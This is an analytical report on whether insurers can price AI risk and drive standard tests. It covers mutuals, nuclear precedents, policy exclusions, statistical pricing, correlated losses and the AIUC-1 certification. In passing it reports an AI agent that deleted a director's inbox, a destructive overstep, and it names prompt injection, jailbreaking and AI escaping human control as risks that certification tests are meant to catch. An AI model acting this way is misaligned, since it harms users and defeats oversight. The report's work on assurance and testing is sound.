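Developers in a mutual might set themselves easy tests. They would have some reason not to, because if five developers shared losses equally, a $2 billion claim against one would cost each of the others $400 million. But a strict test might delay all five members' products, and they might go years without losing any money because of an easy one. A government that required the insurance would probably need to check the tests too.

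### The nuclear precedent

Trout's model is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers has a monopoly on certain insurance that plant operators must buy, and Trout compares its origins to the pool he would threaten to impose on AI insurers. Operators later formed a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The law also placed all liability for a nuclear accident on one party, so insurers didn't have to provide separate cover for everyone else who might have been to blame. Trout thinks the same approach could increase the supply of AI cover and lower the price of that cover.

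Weil also objects to the precedent's cap on liability. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. He thinks a cap makes sense if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims, but not if it is to prevent catastrophes. Once a company's losses reach the cap, it has no financial reason to prevent further damage.

Trout accepts that a cap could make companies less careful, but thinks a high one would do little harm, because developers and insurers probably wouldn't do much more to prevent accidents once the possible loss was already very large. His argument depends on whether the precautions against a $2 billion accident also prevent a $200 billion one. Better protection for a model's weights might prevent both. But a developer could stop criminals from using its model for fraud and still not know whether the model would try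 to escape human control. If the worst AI disasters need precautions of their own, Weil's objection is stronger.

Nuclear insurers also worked alongside detailed government regulation, so it is hard to say how much of the industry's safety record is due to them. Weil adds that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but that nobody can yet write rules that would make frontier AI safe. Someone inspecting a frontier model therefore has much less to go on than an engineer inspecting a reactor for an insurer, and a law requiring the inspection wouldn't supply the missing knowledge.

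### Box-ticking and crowding out

Any legal duty creates demand for the cheapest way to satisfy it. Trout acknowledges that critics of regulation by insurance have found insurers that encouraged customers to tick boxes to avoid liability. Audits could also become a box-ticking exercise. A developer in Illinois breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own safety framework, so it has a reason to promise little in it.

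Trout's answer is to expose the insurer to large losses, since an insurer with $2 billion at stake on each of a few developers should want to work out in advance how a disaster might happen. Strict liability would help too, because a developer couldn't defend itself in court by showing a completed checklist. Weil and Arnold oppose legal shields. Without them, a developer that passed its audit could still have to pay for the harm it causes, which would also give it a reason to do more than the audit requires.

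Compulsory insurance could also weaken liability itself, because insurers with more claims to pay might lobby governments to limit what victims can recover. Trout replies that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that courts in many places award more when a defendant has insurance. He also cites a study of changes to American liability law in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little evidence that insurers had much influence. These points are fairly reassuring about insurers, but less so about AI developers, who would own the mutual in his preferred plan and have their own reasons to want less liability.

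Effective private oversight might also crowd out direct regulation. If an insurer already examined every frontier developer, a government might see no need to hire its own experts, and would then struggle to tell whether the insurer was doing its job. Trout calls this a "very warranted concern" and says it needs its own paper. He replies that the threat of government action can keep private regulators strict, and that insurers sometimes develop a safety measure and then lobby to make it compulsory, as they did with airbags. But AI insurers would have no federal safety rules comparable to those that car insurers could build on.

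## Whether insurers can price AI risk

Insurers have no financial reason to test for risks they exclude, so their demand for tests depends on what their policies cover. If a policy doesn't mention AI, the insurer may have to pay for harm caused by an AI agent it never asked about.

### What ordinary policies cover

Most American commercial insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of the data company Verisk, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. ISO's optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026, come in three main forms. As Insurance Journal (2026) describes them, CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the cover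 for a company's products and finished work.

The forms define generative AI as a trained model that can "create content or responses", according to Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*. That would include most AI customer-service agents. But a passenger misled about a refund loses money and isn't physically injured, so the exclusions would probably make little difference to a claim like Jake Moffatt's. They would matter if a restaurant's AI agent wrongly told a customer with a peanut allergy that a dish was safe and the customer had a reaction.

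Claims like Moffatt's fit better under errors-and-omissions policies, but some insurers are adding AI exclusions to those policies too. Berkley, for example, has an "absolute" exclusion for both errors-and-omissions and directors-and-officers policies. It applies to any claim arising out of the use of AI "by any person or entity", according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

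Rosanes's *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, had found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions by 31 July 2026. The records came from 49 states and Washington, DC, and 2,369 were in force. An insurer that files one form in 40 states presumably adds 40 records. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* describes the 2,369 as exclusions for general liability policies, but they also include exclusions for other types of policy, such as errors and omissions.

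The count is also a poor measure of how many customers have lost cover. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion that is in force, and AIG told the Illinois regulator it had no immediate plans to use the ones it had asked for. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write ISO's forms, told Insurance Journal in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them.

Some of the resistance to AI exclusions comes from brokers. In October Nick Studer, who runs the brokerage arm of Marsh, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". Marsh, the world's largest insurance broker, would advise clients to avoid insurers that imposed such exclusions, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times. Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so Marsh has an interest in keeping it available. Marsh also places enough business for insurers to take the threat seriously.

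Insurers have few AI-related claims to guide them. Marsh's chief executive, John Doyle, said that very few had arisen so far (Saini, *Les exclusions générales relatives à l'IA dans les polices d'assurance*). In the first half of the year, the cyber insurer Resilience (2026) recorded no losses from attacks specific to AI, such as hijacking an agent with hidden instructions. But in a Gallagher survey, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered AI-related losses (Rosanes, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Both findings could be true, because many losses never become claims and insurers may record others under a different cause.

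### Where the 90% figure comes from

Silent cover is cover for AI losses under a policy that neither names nor excludes them. A widely repeated estimate puts more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure in this category. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) attributes the estimate to AIUC, while Hindustan Times attributes it to the insurance broker Aon.

These are probably the same estimate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July study led by AIUC (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), dates it to March 2026 and cites another source for it. Three of the study's co-authors work at Aon, so the number may well have come from there, and AIUC and Aon shouldn't count as two independent confirmations. The study applies the estimate only to exposure from AI agents, while the newspaper applies it to AI risks in general.

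Silent cover is hard to measure because insurers don't record a risk they haven't asked about. AIUC also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it arranges the specialist cover that would replace silent cover, and some people in the industry have called its warnings overblown. Most cover for AI is plausibly silent, given how few policies mention AI, but the 90% figure is best read as an informed guess.

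If most cover is silent, most insurers do not currently price AI risk and have little reason to request a test. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their customers managed AI risk adequately. In a separate Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The AIUC-led study describes this as a disconnect. There may be one, but "adequate" is a lower standard than "mature", and the two surveys asked about different companies.

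Exclusions could increase demand for tests indirectly. A company that loses its silent cover may buy a dedicated AI policy, and the insurer that sells it has to decide what to charge.

### What dedicated policies pay for

Joerg Proeve, who advises insurers on technology, writes in Insurance Thought Leadership about the first insurance products designed specifically for AI risk. The table combines his account with the Financial Times's reporting on Armilla.

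| Provider | What triggers payment | What the provider relies on beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | The model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold, or it produces discriminatory results | A measure of accuracy precise enough to set the threshold |
| Armilla | A customer sues over an AI tool that underperforms | Experience from more than 500 evaluations of AI systems |
| Testudo | A liability claim over AI | Data on past AI lawsuits, which are still few |
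| AIUC | A liability claim over an AI agent | Certification against AIUC-1, including thousands of simulated attacks |

Three of the four rely on some kind of test, but each uses a different one. Munich Re's threshold is specific to the customer's model, so a bank's fraud detector and an airline's chatbot could both have 95% thresholds that measure unrelated things. AIUC comes closest to a common test because it certifies every agent against one standard, although the insurer Beazley issues the policies.

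Most of the market does much less. A technology company can buy an ordinary errors-and-omissions policy with an added clause about AI, at a price based on its revenue, staff numbers, industry and past claims. Proeve calls the total premium for dedicated AI liability cover "immaterial".

Dedicated policies can also cover less than their names suggest. According to Bloomberg Law, some cover only a declared model used for its declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. The first restriction makes sense if the insurer has tested only the declared model. The second could exclude almost any agent built on a large language model, since even the model's developers can't fully explain why it gives a particular answer.

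Munich Re's policy pays up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times. George Lewin-Smith, Testudo's chief executive, says the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but at that scale "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance and benefits from the impression of a shortage, but Anthropic also warns, in the registration statement for its share offering, that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits, so Anthropic's is weak evidence of what insurers would sell.

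A low limit also restricts how much testing an insurer will pay for. Suppose a $5 million examination of a frontier developer leads to changes that reduce the yearly chance of a claim for the full policy limit from 2% to 1%. With a $50 million limit, the insurer would save an expected $500,000 a year, so the examination would take ten years to pay for itself. With a $2 billion limit, the expected saving would be $20 million a year.

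### From a clean test to a premium

If a laboratory asks an airline's agent 5,000 questions, chosen at random from those passengers really ask, and the agent makes no false promises, the insurer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the true failure rate is below about 0.06%. If the true rate is p, the chance of 5,000 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^5,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.06%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives approximately the same bound by dividing three by the number of trials.

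At a rate of 0.06%, a million questions a year could lead to about 600 false promises. The table gives the same calculation for larger tests, assuming that each false promise costs $812, as Air Canada's did.

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures in a million uses | Yearly cost at $812 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 600 | $487,200 |
| 50,000 | 0.006% | 60 | $48,720 |
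| 500,000 | 0.0006% | 6 | $4,872 |

The insurer can turn this into a premium. Trout says insurers usually aim to pay out 40% to 60% of their premiums in claims. A cautious insurer that aimed for 50% and priced at the upper bound would charge $974,400 after the smallest test and $97,440 after the next. Paying for the 45,000 extra trials would cut the airline's premium by $876,960 a year, provided they found no failures. But a rival insurer might guess that the agent was much safer than the upper bound implies and offer a low premium without the extra trials.

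This calculation works only if the trials are independent. If the laboratory took 50 questions and reworded each 100 times, the agent might handle every version of a question the same way. The insurer would then effectively have only 50 independent trials, and the upper bound would be about 6%, which allows up to 60,000 failures a year.

Simulated attacks can find weaknesses to fix, but they don't give the failure rate in normal use, because testers deliberately choose inputs that passengers rarely use. Suppose testers trick the agent in 2% of attempts. If one passenger in 10,000 tries such a trick, the insurer should expect two successful attacks in a million conversations. If one in 100 tries, it should expect 200. The test doesn't measure how many passengers will try. A passenger who finds a trick that works can also repeat it or post it online, so the success rate may rise above 2%. And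 the agent could resist every attack and still misread the fare rules when someone asks an ordinary question.

The insurer also needs to know what each failure will cost, which a test that only counts wrong answers doesn't measure. If ten of the 600 failures were mistaken payments of $50,000 each, the total would roughly double, to about $979,000. One very large claim could cost more than all the others combined. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million over false statements in its AI search summaries. A court may award much less or nothing, but $110 million equals about 135,000 claims of Moffatt's size.

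The agent may also change during the policy. Suppose it makes no errors for three months, and then the developer updates the model and the failure rate rises to 0.5%. Over the remaining 750,000 questions the airline would make 3,750 false promises, more than six times what the original test allowed for the whole year. The insurer could require a new test after every update, which costs money, or cover only the version it tested, which could leave the airline without cover because of a change it didn't make.

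Proeve says he has seen no public demonstration of how to get from test results to the frequency of losses, then to their size, and then to the total across an insurer's customers. He quotes a June 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which said that current evaluations "were not designed for underwriting and are not fit for that purpose". Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, and propose using test scores in place of some of the missing claims data and adjusting for a customer's industry, safeguards and amount of AI use. This seems workable for refund mistakes, which are frequent and cheap enough for an insurer to check its estimates within a year or two.

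### When many customers share one model

An insurer that prices each customer correctly can still go bankrupt if all its customers make claims at once. Suppose it has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance a year of a $1 million loss. The expected total is $10 million a year whether the losses are independent or all come from the failure of one shared model, but in the second case the insurer has a 1% chance each year of facing $1 billion in claims.

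| | Independent losses | All customers share one failing model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims a year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard deviation | About $3 million | About $100 million |
| A typical year | About ten claims | No claims |
| Money needed to pay claims with 99.5% confidence | About $19 million | $1 billion |

If losses are independent, the insurer's total losses are usually close to $10 million a year. With a shared model, the insurer has a 99% chance each year of paying nothing and a 1% chance of losing $1 billion. It could go many years without a claim and mistake that for evidence of good underwriting.

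If investors want a 10% yearly return on the $1 billion held in reserve, the insurer must earn $100 million for them on top of the $10 million it expects to pay in claims. That comes to $110,000 per customer for $1 million of cover. With independent losses, the same calculation gives about $11,900.

Correlation also reduces the discount an insurer can offer for good test scores. Suppose a better model reduces the yearly chance of a loss from 1% to 0.6%. If losses are independent, the insurer expects fewer claims and needs less capital, so the premium could fall by almost 40%. If all customers share the model, expected claims fall from $10 million to $6 million, but the insurer still needs the $1 billion in capital, because a 0.6% chance of ruin is above the 0.5% it can accept. The premium falls by less than 4%. The insurer would then have more reason to limit how many customers use the same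 model than to offer discounts for good scores.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. If the 1,000 customers were split evenly among three models that failed independently, the standard deviation would still be about $57 million. But customers that use the same model don't always suffer losses together. A flaw that makes airline agents invent refund rules might not affect a bank that uses the model to summarise documents.

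Insurers can usually pass some of their risk to reinsurers, but correlated losses can hit reinsurers too. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, add-ons and exclusions. They conclude that dependence on a few models is the clearest new problem, because one failure can hit many insurers at once. A reinsurer that covers ten insurers may then face the same loss from all ten. According to AI Central, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a loss that hit thousands of companies together.

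Cyber insurance shows that an insurance market can survive some losses that share a cause. Trout cites estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion in insured losses from the faulty CrowdStrike software update that crashed computers around the world in 2024. Early reports suggested that the outage didn't raise premiums much. But cyber policies contain many exclusions and reduced limits for catastrophes, so insurers covered only part of the damage.

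Trout and colleagues, including Kalinich, recommend a similar precaution for AI. They advise insurers to exclude correlated losses that they can't yet insure, such as those caused by the failure of an upstream model. This may be prudent, but it would weaken the case that insurers will drive standard tests. A common set of tests is easiest to design for the model itself, and an insurer that excludes the model's failures has much less reason to pay for those tests. The insurer would still want to test the airline's instructions, permissions and safeguards, but these differ from customer to customer.

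The exclusion could also be hard to apply. If an agent promises a refund that the rules don't allow, the fault could lie in the developer's update, the airline's instructions or both. According to the AIUC-led study, insurers would need detailed logs to enforce such exclusions. They might therefore demand good record-keeping before they demand a test.

### Monitoring instead of past claims

Some people in the industry hope that continuous monitoring can replace the missing claims history. An insurer would receive data on an AI agent's errors, changes in its behaviour, and how often people override it. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in an article on Mondaq, calls this a potential "actuarial substitute". The article quotes Nik Kairinos, who runs Raids AI, a company that sells such monitoring.

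Unlike a single test, monitoring records the questions passengers actually ask and can detect a change soon after an update. If a monitor checked a million conversations and found no false promises, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about three in a million, compared with 600 in a million after the 5,000-question test.

That assumes the monitor detects every failure. A passenger who receives a wrong answer about refunds may never find out, and the software that checks the agent may make the same mistake about the fare rules. The monitor counts errors, not lawsuits or damages, so the insurer would still have to link the monitor's records to later claims. This should be possible for errors that cause claims every month.

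Monitoring helps much less with rare disasters. To show with 95% confidence that a company's yearly chance of disaster is below 1%, an insurer needs about 300 company-years without one. A thousand independent customers would provide that within four months. If disaster could come only from a failure of the model they all share, each year would count as one observation. The insurer would then need about 300 years, and the model would have changed long before then.

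Customers may be as reluctant to share this data as they are to share test results, and insurers may not want it either. In Insurance Thought Leadership, Proeve says he learned at a cyber insurance company that an insurer may be sued if it finds a weakness and does nothing. Even detailed records can be hard to interpret. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, by James Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, describes an agent that deleted the inbox of a director at Meta's AI laboratory. Reconstructing what the agent had done, and why, was not straightforward.

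### How insurers priced earlier catastrophes

Insurers have priced some catastrophes without much claims history. Trout reviews their record on cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism. He concludes that they do fairly well with risks they know about but can't measure precisely, and badly with risks they haven't considered.

Trout judges cyber insurance by loss ratios, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. In 2017 the NotPetya attack alone caused $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Trout treats a ratio below 40% as a sign that insurers are charging too much. Ratios rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to criminals exploiting the sudden move to remote work during Covid-19. He therefore counts those losses as a failure to foresee a pandemic. He may be right, but this excludes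 the worst years from the record of how well insurers priced cyber risk, and they had to pay the claims either way. Trout also accepts that a good overall loss ratio is little evidence that insurers priced individual customers correctly.

Life insurers already modelled epidemics and coped fairly well with Covid-19. But insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. AI exclusions could fail in the same way. National Law Review points out that a very broad definition of AI may be ambiguous, and that courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

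Nuclear power is Trout's best example. A 1981 study inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious reactor accident about once in 400 years of operation. A 1975 government-commissioned report had estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. American Nuclear Insurers' ratings of individual plants also correlate with the regulator's findings.

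This is good evidence that specialists can price a rare disaster, but the comparison makes the insurers look somewhat better than it should. Premiums include a margin for profit and uncertainty, so a high premium doesn't prove that an insurer expects frequent accidents. The study also came two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, which the government could not have considered in its estimate. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum cover from American Nuclear Insurers has barely grown since 1957.

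Terrorism cover before 2001 is the closest parallel to silent AI cover. American insurers usually included it in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge. When they cut it back after the attacks of 11 September, the price of each dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold.

Trout treats terrorism on the scale of the 2001 attacks as a risk insurers had failed to imagine. Insurers have already imagined the failure of a widely used AI model, so on his account they should do better this time. But they knew about terrorism before 2001 too, and American insurers had barely reacted to earlier attacks that caused losses of hundreds of millions of dollars.

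## Certificates for AI agents and who is making them spread

An insurer with no past claims to learn from can write its own test and offer cover to companies that pass it. AIUC comes closest to this with AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that it launched in 2025.

AIUC-1 may be good evidence that insurers will drive standard tests, depending on whether its results let an underwriter compare one agent with another and whether companies get certified to satisfy insurers or customers.

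### What AIUC-1 asks for

In July 2026 AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* and its list of requirements to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The list contains 51 current requirements in six domains. Under these are 130 detailed controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional, according to *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* by Jack Limebear. He writes marketing content for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate. He says the requirements also vary with what an agent can do, so a voice agent faces some that a text agent doesn't.

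| Domain | Requirements | Example | Requirements for third-party tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from taking unauthorised actions | 1 |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive or deceptive answers | 3 |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent made-up answers | 2 |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent did | None |
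| Society | 2 | Prevent criminals from using the agent for cyberattacks | None |

Six of the 51 requirements call for outsiders to test the agent's behavior at least every three months. The tests cover deliberate attacks, harmful answers, answers outside the agent's job, made-up answers, misuse of tools, and any other high risks the company has identified. Tools are other software the agent can operate, such as an airline's payment system.

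For the remaining requirements, companies mostly show auditors documents, settings, logs or the results of internal tests. Some of this evidence is technical, such as the settings that separate one customer's data from another's, but some is only paperwork. For example, a company needs a written plan for handling made-up answers that cost customers a lot of money. The plan must say who is responsible and how staff will tell the customers. Such a plan might have helped Air Canada correct its chatbot sooner after Jake Moffatt complained, but an auditor can't tell from a plan whether anyone would follow it.

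The main evidence for the two society requirements is the model developer's own test results on cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company using the model can add its own filters, but the standard lists these as optional.

### From choosing an agent to a certificate

A company that wants to certify an AI agent first decides what the certificate will cover. Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive who has long written about compliance certificates, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, which leaves this choice largely to the company. An airline could certify a customer-service agent that answers questions about refunds and leave out a second agent that pays them. A customer who saw only the badge on the airline's website wouldn't know that the certificate didn't cover the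 second agent.

AIUC then compares the airline's safeguards with the standard. Schellman, an accounting firm that audits against AIUC-1, says AIUC works with the company to fix any gaps, including by updating policies and making technical changes. Once the airline has fixed them, AIUC attacks the live system to see whether the safeguards work.

AIUC gives the Financial Stability Board an example that fits the airline well, in which an agent might pay an unauthorised refund. The company shows that the agent can use only approved tools, has a limit on its transactions, and keeps a record of every tool call. A tester then checks whether these safeguards work by trying to make the agent exceed its authority.

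An outside auditor reviews the evidence and writes a report. According to Sensiba (2026), another accounting firm, the review covers the deployed system's code, settings and logs. Limebear says the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC says it issues the certificate itself after reviewing the auditor's material. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests and approves the auditors, which creates a conflict of interest.

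Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, and the certificate lasts a year. The process can be quicker for a company that builds on a certified platform. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got a voice agent built on ElevenLabs' platform certified in four weeks, and its engineers spent less than two hours configuring the tests. Limebear says companies that use the platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met, which would leave at least 13 to meet if all 51 applied.

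This could make certificates spread quickly, because one platform can do most of the certification work for hundreds of customers. But hundreds of certificates might then depend largely on the same safeguards, which would give insurers another source of correlated losses.

### What counts as a pass

AIUC bases its attack scenarios on real incidents. One common attack is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text the agent will read, such as an email asking for a refund. Another is jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so the model ignores its rules. ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a vendor's guide, also puts the number of scenarios above 5,000.

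The results include pass and fail rates for each category, according to Limebear, but the July standard sets no numerical pass mark. Under the standard, companies are expected to list their own risks, grade the severity of each, and fix problems that the tests reveal. The scope of much of the testing depends on each company's list. A certificate therefore means that the auditor and AIUC found the safeguards adequate, not that the agent passed a fixed share of a fixed set of tests.

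Suppose AIUC runs 400 tests for made-up answers on each of two airlines' agents. The first agent fails two and the second fails 20, but the second passes a retest after its airline fixes the faults. Both airlines could get the same certificate. An underwriter who saw the full reports could tell the two agents apart, provided AIUC had used the same 400 tests and scored the answers the same way.

Passing every test would still leave some doubt about the true failure rate. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly across categories, each category had about 417 of them. By the rule of three, a category with no failures could still have a failure rate as high as about 0.7%, even if the tests were independent.

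AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor reviews everything again after a year. Brundage and colleagues found that outside testing of frontier models mostly happened under custom contracts, so a fixed timetable is an improvement. But if the airline's agent answers a million questions a year, it answers about 250,000 between tests. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

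The standard also calls for companies to decide which changes to an agent need formal approval. One of its examples is a 10% change in the agent's test performance. If an update lowered an agent's accuracy from 97% to 91%, the drop of about 6% wouldn't reach that threshold, but the agent would give three times as many wrong answers. An airline could set a stricter threshold, and an insurer would probably want it to.

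AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should reassess the affected part of the system whenever an agent's model version or instructions change or it gets a new tool. For an agent that changes every few weeks, this would be much more useful than waiting for the next quarterly test.

AIUC may also revise the standard each quarter. In early 2026, for example, it merged two requirements into others. Regular revisions help keep the tests current as new attacks appear, but an agent certified in January may have faced different tests from one certified in October. AIUC recommends recording which version of the criteria each assessment used.

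### What certification did for ElevenLabs' insurance

ElevenLabs says it was the first voice AI company to get both the certificate and insurance. Limebear writes that the certificate made possible "first-of-its-kind insurance coverage" for the agents that ElevenLabs' customers deploy. He doesn't name the insurer or give the policy limit, the premium, or what ElevenLabs would have paid without the certificate.

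This supports the claim that passing AIUC's process can help a company get insurance, but not that a better score lowers the premium. Showing that would take a case where an insurer charged two similar companies different premiums because of their test results, or lowered one company's premium after its results improved.

A certificate that only qualifies a company for insurance gives it no reason to improve after it passes. Suppose every certified airline pays $50,000 for the same cover. An airline that spends $20,000 to cut its agent's failures from 20 to two in 400 tests gets no discount. If the insurer used the scores and took $30,000 off the premium, the improvement would pay for itself within a year. Trout and colleagues have proposed using test scores in pricing, but ElevenLabs does not indicate in its account of its certification whether its insurer did so.

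ElevenLabs may also value the insurance partly because it can use it to attract customers for its agents, much as Microsoft used its promise to cover copyright claims.

### How it compares with other kinds of proof

Companies that sell AI agents can offer customers several other kinds of proof. The oldest is SOC 2, a report in which an accountant examines the controls at a company that provides services to other businesses, using criteria written by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report might cover whether the company consistently removed former employees' access to customer data over the past six months, but it wouldn't normally cover whether the company's chatbot gives correct answers.

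ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessment. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* explains that the organisation has to define the management system that the auditor will examine. An airline could manage its AI carefully, keep excellent records and still choose an agent that invents refund rules. One advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that a companion standard, which iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) describes, sets rules for certifiers' competence and impartiality, while AIUC approves its own auditors.

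AILuminate is the closest of these to an evaluation battery. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and academics, released the first full version in December 2024. The test gives language models a large set of prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. MLCommons keeps the official prompts hidden so that developers can't train on them. Other AI models judge whether each answer breaks the rules, and the tested model gets one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent".

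Most AILuminate grades depend on how a model compares with a reference system. If the reference breaks the rules in 4% of its answers, a model that breaks them in 1% gets "very good" because its rate is less than half the reference's, while a model that breaks them in 3% gets "good". An underwriter can therefore tell which model did better on the same task. But like any general test of models, AILuminate doesn't cover what the airline has added, such as its fare rules and the agent's permissions.

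| | What it examines | What the reader gets | Can two systems be compared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls | An accountant's report and opinion | No, because each company describes its own controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certificate | No, because each organisation defines its own scope |
| AIUC-1 | A particular agent and its safeguards | A certificate, with a detailed report for the company | Not from the certificate; possibly from the pass rates |
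| AILuminate | A language model's answers to hazardous prompts | A grade | Yes, if both took the same version |

An insurer covering the airline would learn most from AIUC-1, because it is the only one of the four that tests the agent the airline uses. But testing each company's own agent makes results harder to compare. AIUC could reduce this problem by giving all customer-service agents a common core of tests and publishing the scores, which would be much more informative than the certificate. Each company would still need extra tests for its own risks.

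AIUC also warns that relying on a few testers or methods can create "correlated false confidence". If 1,000 companies pass the same tests and the tests miss a flaw, all 1,000 may be exposed to it. An insurer needs a common test to compare its customers, but the more it relies on that test, the more a mistake in the test could cost it. The insurer might therefore want a second, independent set of tests even if the first became standard.

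### Who has adopted it

Companies began announcing AIUC-1 certificates within months of the standard's launch. Recraft (2025), which makes image-generation software, announced its certificate on 22 December. Schellman (2026) became the first authorised auditor about six weeks later. Recraft's certificate therefore came before the public announcement of the present arrangement, in which authorised outside firms review the evidence.

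In July 2026, Drata, which sells software for managing compliance, added AIUC-1 to its product. Sensiba got provisional approval as an auditor that summer. AIUC then watched Sensiba audit Cresta, which makes AI for customer service. Sensiba announced its full accreditation on 4 November, when it was still one of only a few accredited firms. The standards organisation BSI also advertises certification in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

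On 19 October, the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification for AI systems and agents, which they described as the first comprehensive, independent review of such systems' business risks (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The partnership could matter a great deal because the AICPA is also responsible for SOC 2, and its members could offer the new certification to the technology companies that already buy SOC 2 reports from them. Members would earn fees from it, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that it improves safety.

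These announcements show that AIUC-1 is used outside AIUC, but not what share of companies that sell agents have a certificate. The companies named here mostly sell AI products to other businesses or use them with their own customers, and none is a frontier developer.

### Whether customers or insurers are asking

The reasons sellers and auditors give for certification are mostly about customers. Recraft says businesses need clear signals that AI systems are secure and accountable. *AIUC-1 Certification*, published by Fin, which makes a customer-service agent, recommends the standard to buyers and security teams. Schellman complains that separate risk assessments slow purchases, and Drata's *New Framework Support* (2026) makes a similar complaint. A corporate customer may send a vendor hundreds of security questions before signing a contract, and a widely accepted certificate could answer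 many of them.

Limebear's list of industries interested in AIUC-1 includes insurance, but mainly because insurers use AI agents to talk to their own customers about policies and claims. An insurer that wants to buy a certified agent is acting as a customer, and it may never ask the companies it insures for a certificate.

Demand from customers may also be weaker than the announcements suggest. Limebear says only that vendors "may" find AIUC-1 in customers' security questionnaires. Zeltser thinks customer requests would be the clearest reason to get the certificate, but also considers what a vendor could gain without them. According to Schellman, more than 60 security leaders from large companies belong to a consortium that supports AIUC-1. Their membership shows interest, but helping with a standard is much easier than refusing to buy from a vendor that doesn't meet it.

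Demand from insurers would leave different evidence. An insurer might ask for the certificate on its application form or include a discount for certified agents in the prices it files with a regulator. Underwriters' requests for evaluation results of any kind are only a step toward demand for the certificate.

A vendor may seek certification much more to win customers than to lower its insurance premium. Suppose certification costs $50,000 a year, wins the vendor one extra contract with a profit of $100,000, and lowers its $60,000 premium by 20%. The contract alone would cover the cost of certification, but the $12,000 discount would not. If customers stopped caring about the certificate, the vendor would drop it even if the insurer still offered the discount.

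SOC 2 shows that customers can make outside security audits common without much help from insurers. Its predecessor, SAS 70, was introduced in 1992 to help accountants audit companies that relied on outside services. Technology vendors began showing SAS 70 reports to customers as proof of security, although the reports were not designed for that. The AICPA introduced SOC 2 in about 2011 to meet this demand. No general law required it, but many corporate customers came to expect a report before trusting a vendor with their data. During much of that time, cyber insurers still based prices mainly on the insured company's revenue and industry.

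But customers and insurers want different things from the proof. A purchasing department usually needs a good enough reason to approve a vendor, and may check only that a report exists. Its employees gain little by rejecting a popular product whose vendor barely passed. Zeltser says promises of "fast and easy" SOC 2 reports have threatened the reports' credibility. An insurer has more reason to read the results closely because it pays for accidents, but only if it can use them to set prices or refuse bad risks.

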